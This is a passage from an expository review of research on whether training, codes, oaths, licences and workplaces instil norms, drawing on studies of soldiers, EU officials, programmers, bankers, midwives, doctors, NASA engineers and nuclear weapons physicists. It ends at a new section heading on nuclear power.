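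In another experiment, Bell varied the share of comrades who objected to a mission with heavy civilian casualties between 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Soldiers in both armies moved towards restraint as the share rose, but the effect tapered off above 50 per cent. Terry and McQuinn infer that trainers need not win over a whole unit, since half or fewer of its members can sway the others. That may be too hopeful, because Bell told soldiers what their comrades thought. In a real unit, those who object may keep quiet, and the others will then never learn how many they are.

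Soldiers also told Bell that the threat of punishment under domestic and military law influenced them far more than the threat of punishment under international law as such. Informal norms and "army values" influenced them more still. If accurate, this ranking supports the training theory, but it is weak evidence against the incentive account because people prefer to think of themselves as principled rather than frightened.

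Both armies also wanted instructors who had faced these dilemmas on operations. They generally gave poor ratings to training by military legal officers, whom they saw as generalists from higher headquarters. Junior Filipino soldiers rated civilian lawyers from the ICRC highly, but the ICRC commissioned the study, so this finding deserves some caution. Young soldiers took their strongest example from the corporals and sergeants who lead them every day, and a course for officers alone does not reach these junior non-commissioned officers.

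An exercise at Australia's Royal Military College shows how far survey answers can differ from conduct. Instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food over a week, then tried to draw them into simulated unethical and unlawful acts. Many went along. When the instructors later played anonymized recordings in class, the cadets were shocked and said the experience had taught them more than any other about the need for a strong moral compass.

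Terry and McQuinn do not say how many cadets gave in, and cadets may do things in an exercise that they would refuse to do in a war. Still, the cadets' shock suggests that they would have predicted better conduct in a survey beforehand. It also suggests that many of them had accepted the norm, though it had probably not become automatic. Following a habit takes little effort, so tiredness should weaken a habit less than it weakens a considered opinion. The college has since added ethics training under stress, and Terry and McQuinn report that this has made cadets adopt norms of restraint significantly more.

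### What people bring with them

In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed cadets from different year groups in 12 ROTC battalions, including those about to become officers. Cadets who leaned Democratic generally gave more weight to protecting civilians than those who leaned Republican when that goal competed with military advantage or the safety of their own side. Part of this gap remained after sustained training.

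Bell and colleagues explain the gap with moral foundations theory, according to which people on the left and right base their moral judgements on different concerns. Whatever its cause, the gap means the political mix of an officer corps partly determines how much its members value restraint. Two armies could teach the same course and end up with different norms because they recruit from different parts of society. But the finding comes from ROTC, where Bell's other surveys found that training changed little when soldiers' lives were at stake. It doesn't show whether four years at West Point would close the gap.

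Earlier experience seems to matter even more among international officials. In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005), the political scientist Liesbet Hooghe examined two surveys of senior European Commission staff, from 1996 and 2002. The Commission is the European Union's executive, and its mission includes defending European interests against narrower national ones. Hooghe reasoned that if such a body could not socialize its own staff, few international organizations could.

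Senior officials of the European Commission tended to support supranational norms, which hold that some authority should lie above national governments. But Hooghe found that their experience within the Commission explained little of this support. Whether they had worked in a ministry at home, which party they were loyal to, and how their country distributed authority explained more. Officials could therefore have come to support European authority before they joined the Commission.

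This counts against the idea that an international bureaucracy moulds whoever joins it. It counts less against the broader theory, because a national ministry is also a bureaucracy, and some of these officials had evidently kept what they learnt in one. The credentials account also predicts little change after hiring, although it attributes officials' norms to universities rather than to ministries and parties.

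Age and immersion may explain the contrast with West Point. Cadets arrive at about 18 with no earlier career and live inside the institution, while senior officials in Brussels go home in the evening and may have spent years working for other employers. If this explanation is right, an employer that hires experienced people should expect to inherit their norms more often than it changes them. Hooghe's surveys can't prove this, because they covered people who had reached the top of the Commission and missed any junior staff who had absorbed its norms and then left.

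### When two norms conflict

The surveys described so far test a norm against an interest, such as a soldier's safety. Sometimes an institution teaches two norms, and an order makes it impossible to follow both. In April 1979, protesters marched towards the presidential mansion in Monrovia, Liberia, over a plan to raise the price of rice. President William Tolbert ordered soldiers to fire on them, and more than 40 people died. The United States had been training the Liberian army for 18 years by then, teaching it both to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders.

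*Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce 2022) tested how soldiers respond to such a conflict. The Liberian army suited this test because the United States had rebuilt it from scratch after the civil war ended in 2003. An earlier draft, *Mixed Messages* (2021), describes the programme and the survey in detail. The first recruits spent three weeks on the laws of war, human rights and relations between soldiers and civilians, until funding shortages ended that course. Later recruits received less American training, and the last groups received none.

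In December 2017 a survey firm interviewed 270 soldiers, about 15 per cent of the force. About half, chosen at random, heard a story in which the police are managing protests over a tariff increase, but the president orders the army to step in and the military commander refuses. The others answered a question about peacekeeping instead. Both groups then said how far they agreed that the army should put the security of the people above that of the government.

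American policy assumes that a well-trained soldier will put the people first. Joyce found that soldiers who had heard the story were less willing to do so, by almost a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. They were also twice as likely to choose an answer that placed unity or success above right and wrong, though this evidence is weaker because the two groups answered differently worded questions. Joyce argues that when soldiers' other norms conflict, they fall back on cohesion, the bonds that let them act together. The story had no clear effect on support for democracy or opposition to military rule.

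Among soldiers who had not heard the story, those with more American training were more willing to put the people first. Among those who heard it, the drop in support came mainly from the trained soldiers. Joyce thinks the training taught them the norms but also bound them more closely to the army, and that under pressure their bond to the army had the stronger effect.

That reading is plausible but weakly supported. Only 49 soldiers in the sample had no American training, and only 22 of those heard the story. The training was also not randomly assigned. The trained soldiers had joined earlier, served longer and more often held command, any of which could strengthen a soldier's attachment to the army. Dropout is less of a problem than usual because the army renewed contracts automatically, which kept soldiers who might otherwise have left. Joyce treats the study as a first test of the argument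 and measures attitudes rather than conduct.

The story's wording also makes the answers harder to interpret. Soldiers who cared most about cohesion chose the answer that it did not matter what the army did as long as it followed the commander and stuck together. Because the commander in this story had refused to send troops, soldiers who acted on that answer would have stayed in barracks and the protesters would have been safe. If the commander had obeyed the president, the same loyalty would have put the soldiers on the streets. Similarly, a unit that favoured the attack could presumably also have swayed the Australian soldiers who listened to their comrades.

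Joyce also asked two Liberian officers what they would do if human rights and civilian control conflicted. They immediately answered "Egypt". They meant 2011, when Egypt's military leaders assured their American counterparts that the army would not fire on civilians protesting against President Hosni Mubarak. Two years later, after Egypt had held democratic elections, the same army seized power.

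## Experiments and licensing records: what codes, oaths and licences change

Bell could not assign cadets to West Point at random, so he could not rule out that the academy attracts people who are more ready to change. Reading a code or swearing an oath takes only a few minutes, so researchers can randomly assign who does so and which text they use. Some also put money at stake and measure what people do. American states do not assign licences at random, but they introduced them in different years, so researchers can compare the states' death records.

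### A code of ethics for programmers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changes such decisions.

Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the backbone was the ACM code of ethics, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". In one, they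 could take data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions in either group. It could have changed few students' answers to the question about the personal drive, since 32 of the 34 who had not seen the code already chose to stay late. It could have changed many more answers to the emissions question, but the response counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

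The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On a question that splits people evenly, a sample of 105 would miss a true shift of 20 percentage points about half the time. The widest gap was about that size. On one question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of professionals with the code chose the same option, compared with 50 per cent of those without it. The gap was not statistically significant after McNamara and colleagues corrected for the number of questions, and the students showed no similar gap. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general appeal. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results.

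The background questions may be more revealing than the main result. Only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of the ACM before the study, and only 39 knew that it had a code. The rest had worked in the occupation for years without encountering its written norms, which could hardly happen to a doctor. The experiment therefore tested a code that had no carrier for most of the people who read it.

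Students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal did answer differently. None of the 19 would write the cheating software, while about a quarter of the others would. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers through such cases. That seems sensible, but knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. The scandal had also cost Volkswagen some $30 billion by then, so anyone who remembers it has learnt about the penalty as well as the norm.

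### Bankers reminded of their jobs

An occupation might also teach people to cheat. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) looked for this effect among 128 employees of a large international bank. A randomly chosen half answered questions about their work, such as how long they had been in banking, and the rest answered questions about their leisure time. Each then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results. Participants knew which side would win about $20 on each toss, so they could claim up to $200 by lying. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but an honest group should report wins on about half of its tosses.

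The bankers who had been thinking about leisure reported wins on 51.6 per cent of tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had been thinking about work reported 58.2 per cent, according to the paper's figures reprinted in the University of Chicago Magazine. At that rate, they were misreporting about one losing toss in six as a win. In a similar experiment, 133 employees of other industries did not cheat more after thinking about work, and Collins, in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, points out that they reported 3 percentage points fewer wins.

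If the result is right, these bankers had attached dishonesty to a role rather than become dishonest people, which is close to what Checkel calls role playing. But a role player needs some idea of what others in the role do. When Cohn and colleagues asked another 142 bankers to predict what bank employees would report, thinking about work did not make them expect more cheating, which does not fit this explanation. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, doubts that the data show a culture of dishonesty and argues that the bankers may have been acting as their profession requires.

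Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 commercial bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Thinking about work made no significant difference in either region. Among Asia-Pacific bankers who did not know of similar research, those reminded of work reported an average of 5.3 wins in ten coin tosses and the others 5.2. Both averages are higher than a fair coin would produce, so some bankers in each group cheated.

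The repetition was not exact. The prize was about $14 a toss, and the reminder may not have worked in the Middle East. The researchers checked it with word puzzles, expecting participants who were thinking about banking to form banking words. Of the 71 Middle Eastern bankers reminded of work, only two completed "_ _ o c k" as "stock", while 47 wrote "clock". But the puzzles did indicate that the reminder worked in the Asia-Pacific sample, and with 620 people a gap as large as the original 6.6 points would have been hard to miss.

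A more serious problem is which banks took part. Rahwan and Fasolo (2019), in *After 2008 the reputation of bankers took a nosedive*, report that they approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. By then the 2014 study was famous, and a bank with something to hide had good reason to refuse. Cohn and colleagues made the same point in their reply, summarized by Ritter (2019) in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, and added that the bank they had studied had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes over its business practices.

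Both results could be correct if the norm belongs to particular banks rather than to banking. But according to a summary from the University of Zurich, Cohn and colleagues also tested 80 employees of other banks, whose results did not differ statistically from those at the main bank. Eighty people is a small sample, however, and the evidence for the original effect was only moderately strong, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirty. The larger study makes it unlikely that bankers everywhere learn to cheat at work, but it provides little evidence about the banks that refused to take part.

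### Twenty-one oaths

After the banking scandals, several experts and regulators proposed that bankers should swear a professional oath, as doctors do. According to the Zurich summary, nobody had yet shown whether one would work. Research on honesty oaths in general was weak. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, cite a review of 124 effects that found a modest average benefit, but signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures. The oaths also differed from study to study in wording, timing and setting all at once, so nobody could tell why some had worked.

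Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. One group took no oath, and the researchers randomly assigned an oath to everyone else. Participants earned money in a sorting task, then reported their income and paid a 35 per cent tax on the reported amount to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by underreporting. The researchers measured tax compliance, the share of actual income that people reported.

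| Main idea of the oath | Tax compliance (%) | Dishonest participants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3 | 31.3 |
| To earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7 | 28.8 |
| Swearing upon one's honour | 84.5 | 28.1 |
| Being an honest person | 84.7 | 27.8 |
| A plain promise of honest information | 85.0 | 27.5 |
| Most people agree that honest reporting is right | 87.0 | 24.3 |
| Misreporting is forbidden in this study | 89.4 | 21.5 |
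| Honest reporting of final income from the sorting task | 89.7 | 18.5 |

Ten of the 21 oaths raised compliance significantly. The best one only named the task and the figure to report, yet it cut the tax lost to cheating from 21.9 to 11.6 per cent. The average gain across all the oaths was 3.9 points, according to IESE, a business school with a researcher on the project. These effects are small compared with the differences between individuals. The best of 21 oaths also tends to look more effective than it is, because luck partly determines which one comes top. After correcting for this, Zickfeld and colleagues put the best oath's effect at about a sixth of a standard deviation.

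Psychologists explain the effect of the wording by arguing that many people who cheat want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as far as they can excuse it. Someone who has promised "honest information in this study" can tell herself that her promise covered only the questionnaire, but she loses that excuse if she has promised to report her final income from the sorting task honestly.

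The results for honour, character and trust were weak, even though a norm is supposed to attach to an identity. People in this experiment responded more to a clear statement of the act than to a reminder of who they were. The finding may not apply to a doctor who swears an oath before her teachers and classmates, because strangers playing an online game have no professional honour to lose. But it fits the theory of routine, in which a line on a form affects behaviour more than a declaration of values does. On that view, an army would gain more from having the artillery officer sign that she has checked this target against the protected list than from having her swear to respect the laws of war.

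The oaths probably worked as reminders. Participants swore them and filed their reports in a single session, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would have lasted a month. Ticking a box had about the same effect as typing out the whole oath.

### Midwives before and after the licence

A licence is a much bigger intervention than an oath, since it may require years of study. Its effect on clients is usually hard to measure, because a modern patient depends on many specialists at once. In the early twentieth century, however, American women typically gave birth at home with one attendant, a doctor or a midwife, who alone was responsible for mother and child. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses these births to study how midwife licensing affected maternal deaths.

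Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require a licence, each in its own year. Researchers can therefore compare the change in deaths in states that passed a law with the change over the same years in states that didn't. Comparing deaths only before and after a law would mislead, because childbirth was becoming safer anyway, and comparing only states with and without licences would mix up the law's effect with that of wealth or climate. Suppose that deaths per 100,000 births fall from 700 to 600 in a state that passes a law, and from 680 to 630 in a state that doesn't. The second state's fall of 50 is taken as what would have happened anyway, so researchers would attribute the other 50 to the law. Anderson and colleagues made this kind of comparison across all the states and years for which they had data, while allowing for differences in population, other health policies, and deaths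 from typhoid and tuberculosis, which reflected the quality of water and milk.

Researchers found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. The average was 648 deaths per 100,000 births, so this meant nearly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000. Midwives attended about 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so if only their clients benefited, those women's risk of death fell by roughly 18 per cent.

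The method assumes that states with new laws would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Anderson and colleagues tested this in several ways. Maternal deaths did not start to fall in the year before a law took effect, as they might have if the law had followed an existing improvement. If people in those states had become more careful about hygiene, deaths from blood poisoning and tetanus outside childbirth should have fallen too, but they were not associated with the laws. The estimate also held when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. This is strong evidence for a historical study, though a reform introduced alongside the licences that helped only mothers could still have contributed.

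Which measures saved the women is less clear, because each law combined several. California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma from a recognized school and an examination. Mississippi required neither and judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence. New York City could inspect a midwife's home and equipment at any time. Much of the teaching was basic. An official in South Carolina wrote in 1920 that it consisted mainly of "what not to do, and the simple rules for ordinary cleanliness". A doctor who trained midwives in North Carolina told them that the law forbade internal examinations and that they would be prosecuted for performing one.

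Neither the licensing records nor the ACM experiment isolates internalization. A licensed midwife may have washed her hands because she believed in it, out of habit or for fear of the inspector. Or she may always have washed them, and the law had removed a competitor who didn't. Mothers' deaths would fall in every case. The ACM experiment tested a written code on its own, but participants had so little exposure to it that a null result is weak evidence about professions that teach their codes for years.

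The campaign for these laws also fits Abbott's theory that professions compete for work. Doctors and health officials blamed midwives for childbed fever, which caused nearly half of maternal deaths at the turn of the century. Yet studies from the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too readily and carried infections from their other patients. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, while others settled for licences. Several states then banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. By 1940 midwives attended only 9 per cent of births. Deaths still fell, so a rule can protect clients even when a rival profession promotes it partly out of self-interest.

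### The economists' objection

Economists have long suspected that licences benefit members of an occupation more than their clients. Licensing keeps people out of the occupation, so those inside can charge more, and many studies have found that licence holders earn more than comparable workers. Some clients can no longer afford the service and turn to something cheaper and worse. With less competition, members may also take less care over their work.

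Licensing midwives could increase deaths among mothers if it raises fees and leads some mothers to turn to neighbours with no experience. Suppose that 8 in every 1,000 mothers die under the care of unlicensed midwives, 6 under licensed ones, and 12 under neighbours. If a share *x* of mothers turns to neighbours after licensing, the death rate per 1,000 becomes 6(1 − *x*) + 12*x*, which exceeds the original 8 when more than a third of mothers switch.

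Some evidence from modern health care supports the objection. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2000 study of US Air Force recruits by Kleiner and Kudrle. Recruits who had grown up in states with the strictest licensing rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than the others, but basic dental work seemed to cost more in those states. Later research on nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, found that barring them from prescribing controlled drugs made children's check-ups more expensive and had no visible effect on infant deaths.

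Defenders of licensing reply that clients often cannot judge quality. A woman in labour in 1910 could not see bacteria on a midwife's hands, and she might not have survived a bad choice to learn from it. An examination removes the least competent practitioners before anyone hires them. The midwife study supports this reply, because its estimate already includes any mothers who switched to worse help. Anderson and colleagues also point out that studies of modern health care usually measure the effect of slightly tightening or loosening rules where licences are already common, whereas the midwife laws introduced licences where there had been none. Both sides may therefore be right, because a basic licence for dangerous work could save lives while further restrictions mostly raise prices.

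Licensing can increase supply if it gives legal standing to practitioners who lacked it. Kiser (2024) studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. She found little evidence of an effect on the health of mothers or infants. The economic case against licensing thus depends on the previous law and on how strict the licence requirements are.

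### Disciplined doctors and their student files

A profession's disciplinary records show which members broke the rules and got caught. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, Papadakis and colleagues (2005) identified 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003. They matched these doctors with 469 others from the same schools and graduation years who had no disciplinary record, then searched both groups' student files for signs of unprofessional behaviour.

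The student files of 39 per cent of the disciplined doctors and 19 per cent of the others contained signs of unprofessional behaviour. After adjustment for other differences, students with such a record had about three times the odds of later discipline. The link was strongest for severe irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinics, but few students fell into that group, so the estimate is imprecise. Poor grades and low admission test scores predicted discipline less well.

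The files are equally consistent with medical schools failing to socialize these students and with differences that existed before admission. The schools had years to teach the norm, noticed that it wasn't taking hold, and graduated the students anyway. But the unreliable students may have been unreliable at 16 and the others conscientious all along, and the files begin only after admission. The study also compared each disciplined doctor with doctors who had attended the same school at the same time. Since everyone in the study had received roughly the same training, it could not measure the effect of that training.

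Even if selection explains the pattern, most students expelled for a record of unprofessional behaviour would never have been disciplined as doctors. Suppose that boards eventually discipline one graduate in a hundred. With the percentages in the study, about 2 per cent of students with such a record would later face discipline, compared with 0.8 per cent of the rest. If a school expelled every student with such a record, it would remove about 49 who would never have been disciplined for every one who would have been.

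Disciplinary records also miss a lot. A board acts on complaints and convictions, so it learns more easily about a doctor who drinks at work than about one who harms patients in ways her colleagues accept. If everyone in a hospital takes a bad practice for granted, nobody there is likely to report it.

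## Field studies of medical training, NASA, a weapons laboratory and nuclear power plants

Researchers can find practices that nobody reports only by watching people at work, questioning them at length or reading what they wrote at the time. Four well-known American studies used such methods to study medical students, space shuttle engineers, nuclear weapons physicists and the nuclear power industry.

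### Medical students in Kansas

In the autumn of 1955 the sociologist Howard Becker began following students at the University of Kansas Medical School, as the first fieldworker in a team led by Everett Hughes. The team sat in on lectures and dissections, followed students to their fraternity houses, and ate and took night call with them. On the wards they stayed with each small group for a week to two months. Their notes filled about 5,000 single-spaced pages, according to *Problems of Inference and Proof in Participant Observation* (Becker 1958). The full study appeared in 1961 as *Boys in White*.

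Becker (1993), in *How I Learned What a Crock Was*, describes how one of their first findings came from an insult. A student called a talkative woman with many aches and pains a "crock" and, when asked, said the word meant someone with a psychosomatic illness. The doctor in charge then presented the next patient's stomach ulcer as a psychosomatic illness, but the students insisted that this patient was not a crock because he really had an ulcer. After a week of such questions, Becker and the students agreed that a crock was a patient with many complaints and no disease that anyone could find.

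Students disliked these patients because examining them took hours, taught nothing new about disease and offered no chance of a cure. Their teachers pointed out that an ordinary practice would be full of such people. This didn't change the students' attitude, because the teachers' only advice was to talk to these patients, and the students felt they had learnt to do that from the first one they saw.

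*Boys in White* reports a similar pattern in study habits. First-year students arrived hoping to learn everything that might one day help a patient. They soon found that nobody could, so they worked out together what the faculty was likely to ask and studied that. According to Becker, students agreed on limits to their work because there was too much of it, examinations were close, and everyone in the class could talk to everyone else.

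In their clinical years, the students might express deeply idealistic feelings about medicine when alone with a researcher, then talk cynically among classmates. Becker suggested that they still had their ideals but that the group discouraged them from voicing them. This is closer to role playing than to internalization, and it implies that a school could change the students' conduct by changing the examinations. Becker points out in his later essay *Making the Grade Revisited* that music students, who choose their own lessons and help set the goals, do not face the same situation.

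Sociologists at Columbia University, led by Robert Merton, disagreed with this picture. They worked mainly at Cornell's medical school, where they found that the faculty treated students as junior colleagues and the students shared their teachers' standards. *The Sociology of Medical Education*, Bloom's 1965 review, compares the two schools. At Kansas, a state school with a traditional curriculum, students appeared cooperative to the faculty and voiced their criticism only to one another. Becker's team claimed that Kansas was typical. Bloom doubted this because research on 14 medical schools had found important differences in their values. He concluded that each team had described a real type of school.

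The two camps also disagreed about whether training makes doctors cynical. The psychologist Eron gave students the same questionnaire several times and found that medical students became more cynical, while law students and nurses became less so. But the medical students started out much less cynical than the law students, and the two groups finished at about the same level. Becker and his colleague Blanche Geer replied that the students were exchanging naive ideas for realistic ones, as young people do everywhere.

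Later measurements confirm a decline, at least in the United States. In *The temporal decline of idealism in two cohorts of medical students*, the average idealism score was 0.23 among first-year students and −0.55 among fourth-years, on a scale where zero is roughly the average for everyone surveyed. Only 89 fourth-years took part, compared with 159 first-years in the first round, so the more idealistic fourth-years may not have answered. Brown (2017) cites a review in which nine of 11 studies found that empathy fell during medical school, but eight of those nine were American. Empathy stayed level or rose in three British studies, and it rose in Portugal and Ethiopia. British students also encounter illness and death, so the decline probably comes from how particular schools train students rather than from the exposure alone.

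The sociologist Frederic Hafferty found an explanation in the hidden curriculum, the lessons that trainees take from their seniors' conduct. In *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education*, Hafferty and Franks (1994) argued that this curriculum shapes a doctor's identity more than formal teaching does, and that ethics classes are only a small part of a student's moral training. The hidden curriculum can teach good conduct as well as bad. In *Hidden Curricula, Ethics, and Professionalism*, Lehmann (2018) gives the examples of a doctor who visits her hospital patient in the evening after clinic and of doctors who sneer at patients who keep coming back.

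The idea of a hidden curriculum fits what Becker saw, but it is hard to test. Hafferty includes slang, rituals, budgets, school policies and methods of evaluation in it, and anyone who looks at all of these will find an explanation for almost any outcome. His practical advice is more specific. He argues in *Beyond curriculum reform* that a century of changes to the syllabus had mostly failed to change medical training and that reformers should work on the school as a whole environment.

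Even a successful reform might wear off. Bloom describes a study in which a team led by Osler Peterson watched general practitioners at work in North Carolina. Among doctors aged 28 to 35, those who had done well at medical school tended to treat patients better, but the link was slight, and after 35 it essentially disappeared. The study measured the quality of care, so it tests norms only indirectly, but it suggests that doctors gradually adopt their colleagues' ways of working, wherever they trained.

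### The shuttle's O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied corporate misconduct and expected to find some at NASA. She couldn't observe the decision to launch, so she reconstructed it from records. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* lists her material, which included the report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, and 160 interviews conducted for the inquiry. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) describes what she calls the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed it.

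Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage either. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found that gas had eaten about a twentieth of an inch into a primary ring. They traced the damage to the putty meant to shield the rings and tried to fix it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning after each repair.

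The engineers also cut into a ring in the laboratory and found that it still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, at about three times the pressure inside the booster. They calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at worst. Erosion violated the original design, but in 1984 the engineers used these results to accept it within a permitted range and recorded that it was no reason to delay future launches.

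Engineers then took this conclusion into the flight readiness review, a series of formal meetings before every launch where they certified each part to successive levels of management and explained whatever had gone wrong on earlier flights. Once some erosion had been accepted as understood, participants in the next review compared new damage with that precedent instead of with the original design. If the shuttle came home, the accepted level for the next flight was roughly the larger of the previous accepted level and the erosion found after the flight. Worse erosion therefore raised the limit, which could come down only if somebody decided to stop and redesign the joint.

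NASA treated the backup ring similarly in its paperwork. In 1982 it recognized that the ring might not seal when pressure bent the joint, and reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. A few months later managers waived the rule that required one. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring failed to seal at all and gas damaged the backup ring. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches, which the booster project's manager waived for every flight that followed. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says the engineers were working on the joint but "really weren't rushing", because even the worst erosion had not made the joint fail.

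The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying if the rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA's managers replied that gas had also leaked past a ring on a warm day. The engineers had brought figures mainly for the flights with damage. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Without that comparison, the engineers could not prove their case, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, continued to oppose the launch.

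Vaughan found that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. Psych Safety's summary of the book describes the decision to launch Challenger as a product of conformity. By 1986 conforming could be fatal, because every earlier acceptance of damage had become part of the procedure. An engineer who objected was arguing against a condition that several levels of management had examined and signed off on. Engineers told the commission that they normally had to prove the shuttle safe, but this time had felt obliged to prove it unsafe. The managers demanded reasons from the people who wanted to wait, which showed that they took launching for granted.

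But the engineers' protest also shows that the norm had not become automatic for everyone. Some had accepted erosion in ordinary weather but objected to launching in the cold. Vaughan's account better explains why managers found the warning unconvincing than why the engineers gave it.

According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, most people blamed groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, until Vaughan's book appeared. But the engineers argued openly for hours, which groupthink does not explain well. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was harsher on the managers than Vaughan was. He noted that the design allowed no erosion, so a ring burnt a third of the way through had no "safety factor of three". He compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first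 shot is little reason to expect to survive the next. His view is compatible with Vaughan's, since a bad argument can become routine, but he thought that people at the time should have recognized it as bad.

Vaughan answers that this is easier to see afterwards. Her chapter *System Effects* explains that the shuttle came back from every mission with anomalies in many parts, so damaged O-rings did not stand out as a signal of danger. She also reports that the board investigating the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found the same pattern with foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the orbiter. Columbia is a second case from the same organization, but it is not an independent test of her theory because Vaughan had worked with the board. Writers have since applied the idea to many other workplaces, including AI companies.

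### The physicists at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied how physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California came to regard designing nuclear weapons as ethical work. This norm is more contested than NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage, which most people would call a mistake. By 2002, Gusterson had been studying weapons scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos since 1984 (Dreifus 2002, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*). He published his main findings in *Nuclear Rites* (1996), which relies on interviews because secrecy kept him out of the scientists' offices (Danny Reviews, *Nuclear Rites*).

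Gusterson found that the weapons laboratory's scientists were a politically mixed group that included many liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, according to MIT News. A simple selection effect would have produced mostly hawks. Three-quarters of the scientists were active Christians, and some suffered when local churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. The scientists shared the belief that the weapons existed to deter war, which allowed a physicist to enjoy a hard technical problem and feel that solving it made the world safer.

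A newcomer's training at the weapons laboratory began with secrecy. The government investigated each recruit before granting a clearance, and those who passed joined a small group who knew things they could not tell their families. MIT Technology Review recounts that one wife learnt what her husband worked on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Secrecy also separated physicists from the people most likely to ask why they did the work. The rules led scientists to watch themselves, for instance by staying away from peace activists' meetings. In a passage reproduced in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson says that the daily practice of secrecy builds loyalty to the group and can lead people to internalize surveillance.

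No public textbook explains how to design a warhead, so young designers learnt from experienced mentors and presumably picked up their reasons along with their methods. The decisive experience was a nuclear test, in which a designer predicted how a device would behave and then saw it explode underground in Nevada. In Gusterson's account, each success strengthened the designers' shared belief that competent people can control these weapons. They then extended that confidence to the political and military setting in which somebody might use the weapons, although the tests gave no evidence about whether deterrence would hold, only about whether a bomb worked as designed.

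People who knew the laboratories have disputed how much ethical thinking went on there. The Los Alamos Study Group reproduces Gusterson's quotations from two of them. Donald King, an administrator who left and joined the antinuclear movement, thought that most employees had come for a well-paid job and had never thought much about its morality. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, reported that people never discussed the ethics of their work. These observations can be consistent with Gusterson's, because an outsider who asks physicists for their reasons will hear some even if the physicists seldom discuss them with each other. Internalization would itself explain why they seldom do.

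It is harder to tell whether the laboratory changed anyone. Physicists who thought nuclear weapons were evil mostly did not apply, and some who came to believe this after joining resigned, as King did. Gusterson could not use his interviews to compare the same people before and after they joined.

Testing stopped in 1992, which provides a partial check on how much the explosions mattered to the norm. Gusterson (2005) describes how the end of testing changed the way the laboratories taught weapons science. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the government built giant lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers to replace the tests, and these helped to recruit and train a new generation. The profession survived without its most dramatic ritual, so either the new machines serve the same purpose or the explosions mattered less than Gusterson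 thought.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

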